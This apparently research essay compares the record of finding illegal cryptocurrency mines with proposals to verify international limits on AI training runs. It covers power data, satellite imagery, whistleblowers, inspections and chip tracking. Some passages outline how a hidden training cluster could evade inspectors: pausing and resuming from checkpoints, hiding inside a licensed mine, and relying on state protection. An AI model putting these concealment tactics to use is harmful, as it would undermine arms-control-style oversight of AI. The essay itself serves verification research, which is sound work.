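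Governments could also ask sellers for their customer records. AI chips have few suppliers, which many proposals for monitoring the chips treat as an advantage. Mining machines have even fewer suppliers. Bitmain has 82% of the market and the top three makers have over 99%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Yet hundreds of thousands of their machines ended up in illegal farms. A concentrated market only helps if sellers record who their customers are and a government can make them share those records.

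Concentrated ownership may be a better reason for optimism. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Inspectors could account for most AI chips by visiting a few owners in two countries. They have no such shortcut for mining machines, because anyone with about $1,200 can buy one.

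### What can a mining site become?

Mining ASICs are useless for AI, but a mining company can reuse its grid connection, its land and sometimes its building. The grid connection is valuable because AI companies are short of power. According to Harper, only four of the leading listed mining companies had not moved into AI or similar computing by June 2025. The largest deal he describes is Core Scientific's agreement to host 590 MW of equipment for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, worth about $10 billion over 12 years. That is $1.4 million per MW each year, compared with about $1.1 million from mining with a recent machine. Hosting income is also steadier, and the customer usually pays for the chips.

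CoreWeave used to be a miner too. It mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum with graphics processors that Core Scientific hosted. In 2022, Ethereum changed its design and no longer needed miners. Graphics processors can also run AI software, so a company that had them could switch to AI in a way that a company with ASICs couldn't. But Sullivan told DCD that the infrastructure for AI still looks very different.

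Converting a mining site for AI takes a lot of work. Core Scientific adds chillers, batteries and backup generators when it converts its sites. Many mining halls have thin walls and little security, and DCD found that companies with the most basic buildings had the hardest time converting them. Corey Needles of the data centre company Ardent said that a 55 MW mining site would have half that capacity or less after conversion to a high standard of reliability.

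By that rule, the Maracay site could have supported about 3.5 MW of AI equipment, or 2,500 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four months. The grid connection would have been adequate, but the chips would have cost around $75 million and the building perhaps another $25 million. An average Malaysian mining site has enough power for only about 57 H100s.

A secret operator could leave out some of the expensive backup equipment. Developers save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, so they can resume from the last copy after a power cut. Sullivan said that customers can accept losing a minute or two of work. Saved copies would also let an operator stop the machines when inspectors were expected and continue afterwards.

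Mining and AI can also share a site. Tyler Page, head of the mining company Cipher, suggested switching on mining machines whenever the AI chips draw less than the available power. This would fill dips in power use that last for minutes, but mining machines couldn't follow second-to-second swings. A licensed mine would make good cover for a secret cluster, because inspectors would expect a large, steady load there.

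The mine's hashrate could expose the deception. A mine drawing 10 MW should produce about 0.35 EH/s at 28.2 joules per trillion guesses, the Cambridge estimate for the industry in mid-2024. If its pool received only half of that, the machines might be old or faulty, or about 5 MW might be going to something other than mining.

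## What does the mining record imply for finding hidden AI training?

No countries have yet agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, but several research groups have worked out how governments could check such a limit. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered building, and countries would have 120 days to find and register them all. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*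 (2026) adds a limit on the chips' total memory, also equal to that of 16 H100s.

The draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what 3,250 H100s could do in 90 days, so 325 H100s could reach it in the same time. They would draw about 0.45 MW, as much as 140 mining machines. Inspectors enforcing this draft would be looking for a site the size of a fairly ordinary illegal mine. Other groups would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training above a fixed number of FLOP. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 10^27, the hidden site would need hundreds of megawatts, and few illegal mines are large enough to be a useful guide to finding it.

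*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested, while methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. Sensors also can't be installed at a site nobody knows about, so the search for hidden sites would depend heavily on people at first.

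In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They think one state can learn the broad outline of another's investment in computing and power without its help, but can't reliably learn what the chips are doing.

The MIRI draft is the easiest to compare with mining because it rates each search method by the size of the cluster. These are Scher and colleagues' ratings for foreign inspectors:

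| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline to register | Power data | Satellite and aerial images | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

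The ratings are judgements rather than test results. The deadlines closely match the times in the second column so that inspectors would reach each cluster before it could finish a banned run. This is sensible but leaves almost no room for delay. In Kazakhstan, the energy ministry was still identifying miners six months after the minister announced the problem. The times are short because they assume that each chip does 2.5 times as much useful work as in the 325-chip example. At the slower rate, 100 chips would need nearly ten months, which would give inspectors more time.

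### Electricity records

National electricity totals would be useless for finding a site this small. A 0.45 MW load equals about 1/33,000 of Kazakhstan's demand on the evening of 10 November 2021.

Records of individual customers are more promising. An AI operator who pays for power appears in them, just as a paying miner does. But many kinds of facility draw a large, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills, hospitals, cold stores and lawful cryptocurrency mines add to the total. The US government has identified 137 mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

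Scher and colleagues would deal with this by visiting suspected sites, if necessary every aluminium smelter, to check that none has been converted into a data centre. That is realistic for the very largest loads, since no country has many of them, but not at 0.1 MW, where the United States has millions of business customers with comparable loads.

They also point out that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments should be more willing to share it. But the records have to be accurate, and in East Kazakhstan power companies allegedly passed household electricity to miners for two years. To detect this, a foreign inspector would have had to notice that the homes seemed to be using far too much electricity, or visit them.

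### Ten million meters

False alarms, already a problem in detecting miners, get worse when the hidden sites are rarer. Suppose a country has 10 million electricity meters, and its utility has software that flags 95% of the sites it is looking for and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other customers. Then:

share of alarms that are real = (sites × 0.95) ÷ (sites × 0.95 + other customers × 0.001)

| Hidden sites | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
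|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 mines | 13,300 | 9,986 | 57% |
| 100 AI sites | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The same software that makes a search for mines quite efficient would send AI inspectors to about 106 addresses for each site they found. These numbers are illustrative. The figure of 14,000 mines is close to the 13,827 premises that Malaysia's utility found, but that search took nearly six years, so fewer would have been running at any one time. The hypothetical detector is also much better than the ones researchers have tested on Iranian miners.

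The example overstates the difficulty in one respect. An inspector looking for hidden AI training could ignore most of the meters, because an ordinary household connection can't power 325 H100s. Suppose only 20,000 customers draw more than 0.4 MW, and the software wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones because factories and cold stores also run day and night. Inspectors would then have 95 real alarms and 1,990 false ones, or about 22 visits for each hidden site found.

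A government could make all 2,085 visits within its own territory. Officials in Sukhumi, the Abkhaz capital, checked 2,229 flats, houses and basements when looking for miners. Foreign inspectors would struggle to make that many visits. Scher and colleagues note that the START I treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Inspectors working on that scale would need other evidence to shorten the list before travelling.

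### Looking from above

Satellites are attractive because using them requires no permission from the country below. They can identify a large data centre mostly by its cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but can need a kind of cooling tower found at only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and everything needed for 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

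One test supports a cut-off of roughly 10 MW for spotting data centres in satellite images. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the Maracay mine in Venezuela, one of the largest in the mining record, drew only about 7 MW, and a cluster that could break the MIRI limit in 90 days would draw far less. No official in the mining cases seems to have credited a satellite with finding an illegal farm.

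The best public effort to track AI data centres from above belongs to Epoch AI. It learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. Its researchers then look at satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, count the cooling units and fans, and estimate the power of the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

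Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that its results were between 77% and 118% of reference figures where these were available. But using the formula for the wrong type of cooler once gave 1.5 GW (1,500 MW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. Some standard Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

The project's handful of researchers have expanded its coverage quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the 13 sites the project covered when it began in November 2025 held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

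This is impressive, but it doesn't show what share of hidden sites Epoch AI would find, because hardly any of these owners were hiding. The 99 sites Epoch AI now lists have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. Their average of about 160 MW is 350 times the load of the 325-chip cluster. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites under 100 MW. It also depends on permits and press coverage, but some countries don't publish permits or allow such coverage. *The Build-out*, Globaia's visual guide based on Epoch AI's data, reports that only three of the 86 sites Epoch AI covered in September were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

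The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 MW and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signature. It found differences between companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground. Satellite images are therefore good for checking declarations about large sites but much weaker for finding small, undeclared ones.

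Heat images show whether a building is operating, which an ordinary photograph often can't. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a satellite heat image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covered a square 3.5 metres on a side, and SatVu said the image showed which parts of the mine were running. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in promoting them, but the claim is plausible. Malaysian officials use heat cameras on drones in much the same way.

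The Texas image is encouraging for inspectors who want to check whether an owner has switched off a declared site. It is less relevant to finding hidden sites, because the mine is one of the largest in the United States and is not concealed, and its heat looks like any other computer's heat. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another report from MIRI, considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other ones. It suggests that infrared could reveal a building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day, but a lawful mine would show the same pattern.

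### People who talk and inspectors who visit

The mining record supports tips more than any other detection method, because an informant doesn't need to understand electricity records. Even so, at most a small share of Malaysia's cases began with a complaint. Neighbours notice noise, heat and strangers, but an AI cluster in an industrial estate gives them nothing odd to report if its operator has a permit and pays the bills.

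Its staff are another matter. Many of the specialists that a training cluster needs would understand what they were working on. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the site, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99^(number of insiders)

If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is 3% for three people, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. The 1% is invented, and insiders at a secret government site wouldn't decide independently, because their employer would have picked them for loyalty and could jail anybody who talked. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The alleged scheme in East Kazakhstan is a reason for caution about relying on insiders, because people inside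 the power companies must have known about it.

An earlier MIRI treaty text, *Article X* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel to encourage them to come forward. Operators can spread training over many small sites at extra cost, but MIRI expects that they would then need so many technicians that someone would expose them.

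A tip is useful only if someone can follow it up, which is why there are proposals for challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. Kazakhstan's experience with illegal mining is good reason to want them, since its raids succeeded quickly once inspectors with a right of entry had firm orders.

They should work even better against AI, because racks of AI chips are much harder to move than mining machines. An operator could stop the training run, but under the MIRI draft an unregistered cluster is a violation even when it is switched off. Abkhazia's ban on importing mining machines similarly lets officers seize idle machines.

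The weak point of challenge inspections is who approves them. Under the draft, an Executive Council must do so by unanimous consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). If that rule also applies to visits to the members' own territory, either country could block an inspection of itself. The other side would at least learn from a refusal where to point its satellites and spies.

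### The host state has the meter data

Governments that controlled the police and, usually, the power company still often did little about mining until blackouts or, in Venezuela, a corruption scandal forced them to act. Secret training would rarely create that kind of pressure. A cluster of a few megawatts whose owner pays for its electricity causes no blackouts, raises nobody's prices and leaves no gap in the utility's accounts. Even a site of several hundred megawatts would cause no shortage if its owner built enough generating capacity first. The host government might also want the resulting model, or be running the project itself, so the difference between governments that are unable to find sites and those that are unwilling to matters more here than it did for mining.

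State protection undermines several search methods at once. The host state holds the customer records, employs the local inspectors, controls its airspace and can threaten people who might talk. Advocates of verification hope that several independent methods will cover each other's gaps. If three methods each find half of all hidden sites and fail independently, together they find 87.5%. But suppose a third of the sites have state protection, and all three methods fail at those sites but work as before elsewhere. The combined rate drops to 58%, and adding more methods of the same sort cannot raise it above 67%.

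Outsiders therefore need either leverage or access, meaning a right to see the records and enter buildings that doesn't depend on the host's goodwill in each case. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds. They find that verification needs the cooperation of the state being checked, because unilateral methods reveal so little about what computers are doing.

Mining offers one decent example of leverage over a government. Abkhazia cracked down on miners in 2023 after it used more Russian electricity than Russia had allotted. Russia wasn't specifically trying to stop mining, but the episode suggests that a government will look harder for hidden machines when someone else controls something it needs.

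MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced AI chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter countries that stay outside an agreement. This seems right for most countries, but it works less well on the coalition's two leaders, the United States and China. The United States receives most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own, so the main leverage each would have over the other is the threat to resume its own training.

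### Can inspectors follow the chips instead?

Governments could avoid most of these difficulties by tracking AI chips from the factory. With mining machines, they let manufacturers sell to almost anyone and then had to search for the machines in places such as barns. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies are involved in making the chips.

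The supply chain for AI chips depends on very few companies. TSMC dominates manufacturing. Only three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search only once, for the chips that already existed when the agreement began.

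Mining machines have even fewer makers than AI chips, so any difference in how well the two can be tracked would have to come from records and enforcement. It is worth spending $100 to track a $30,000 AI chip but not a $1,200 mining machine. But the higher price also makes a suitcase of AI chips far more rewarding to smuggle.

Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably been smuggled into China by late 2025, despite American export controls. They don't explain how they arrived at this range, and its width shows how uncertain the estimate is. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is separate evidence that a lot of hardware has been diverted.

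Epoch AI estimates that customers had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by then, so the smuggled chips were between 0.7% and 7% of the total. Missing only 0.7% would be an excellent result for a customs service, but here it amounts to about 100,000 H100s, enough for about 300 clusters that could each perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

The smuggling of chips into China isn't quite a fair test of chip tracking. Export controls barred sales to certain buyers but did not require tracking each chip to its destination, and China had no reason to stop imports it wanted. If China had joined an agreement, its customs officers would in theory be helping. The smuggling does show that a ban on sales is no substitute for tracking, and that any agreement would begin with a large number of chips in unknown places.

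Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough figure for that initial problem. Of 20.2 million AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others, some of them known small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after more work. An inspector who knows who owns the chips still has to find out which building they are in, but can ask the owner. Malaysian police who break into an empty shop usually don't know whom to ask.

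Waiting for the missing chips to wear out may not help much. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do what takes 9,000 today. Their draft therefore also restricts research, which would be harder to police than chips and has no parallel in mining.

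### How many misses are too many?

A grid operator benefits from every mining machine that inspectors switch off, so halving illegal mining is a success. If Kazakhstan had 350 MW of grey mining and closed 200 MW of it, the country had 200 MW more for other users, and the remaining 150 MW was a tolerable nuisance.

A ban on dangerous training must meet a much stricter standard, since one successful run might defeat it. If inspectors have an independent chance p of catching each of n secret sites, their chance of catching them all is p^n. With a capture rate of two-thirds, about the best that Kazakhstan may have achieved, they would catch all of three sites only 30% of the time. To be 95% sure of catching all of ten sites, they would need a 99.5% chance of catching each one, which is far higher than any mining crackdown achieved.

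Police would also have to find AI sites quickly. If they find an illegal mine after a year, they can still stop it from drawing more electricity. An AI site found after a year may have finished training nine months earlier, and the operator can copy the model to another computer. Iran found perhaps 7–15% of its illegal machines each year. At that rate, a site would have a 2–4% chance of being found during a 90-day training run.

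The standard is less hopeless than this for two reasons. First, Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level they consider dangerous, so a single run slightly over it shouldn't be a catastrophe. The largest models of 2026 took about a thousand times as much computing. The margin below the dangerous level shrinks as training methods improve. Second, an operator who wanted to go ten times over the limit would need ten times as many chips or ten times as long, and would be easier to catch.

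The risk of discovery could also deter a government more than it deters illegal miners. Miners can absorb the losses from a raid because machines are cheap and fines are small or uncollected. A government caught with a secret cluster could lose chips worth tens of millions of dollars, face sanctions and see its rivals resume their own training. A 50% chance of discovery would do little to deter a miner in Johor, but it might be enough to deter a state that cares about those consequences. It would not deter a government that believed the finished model would protect it from punishment.
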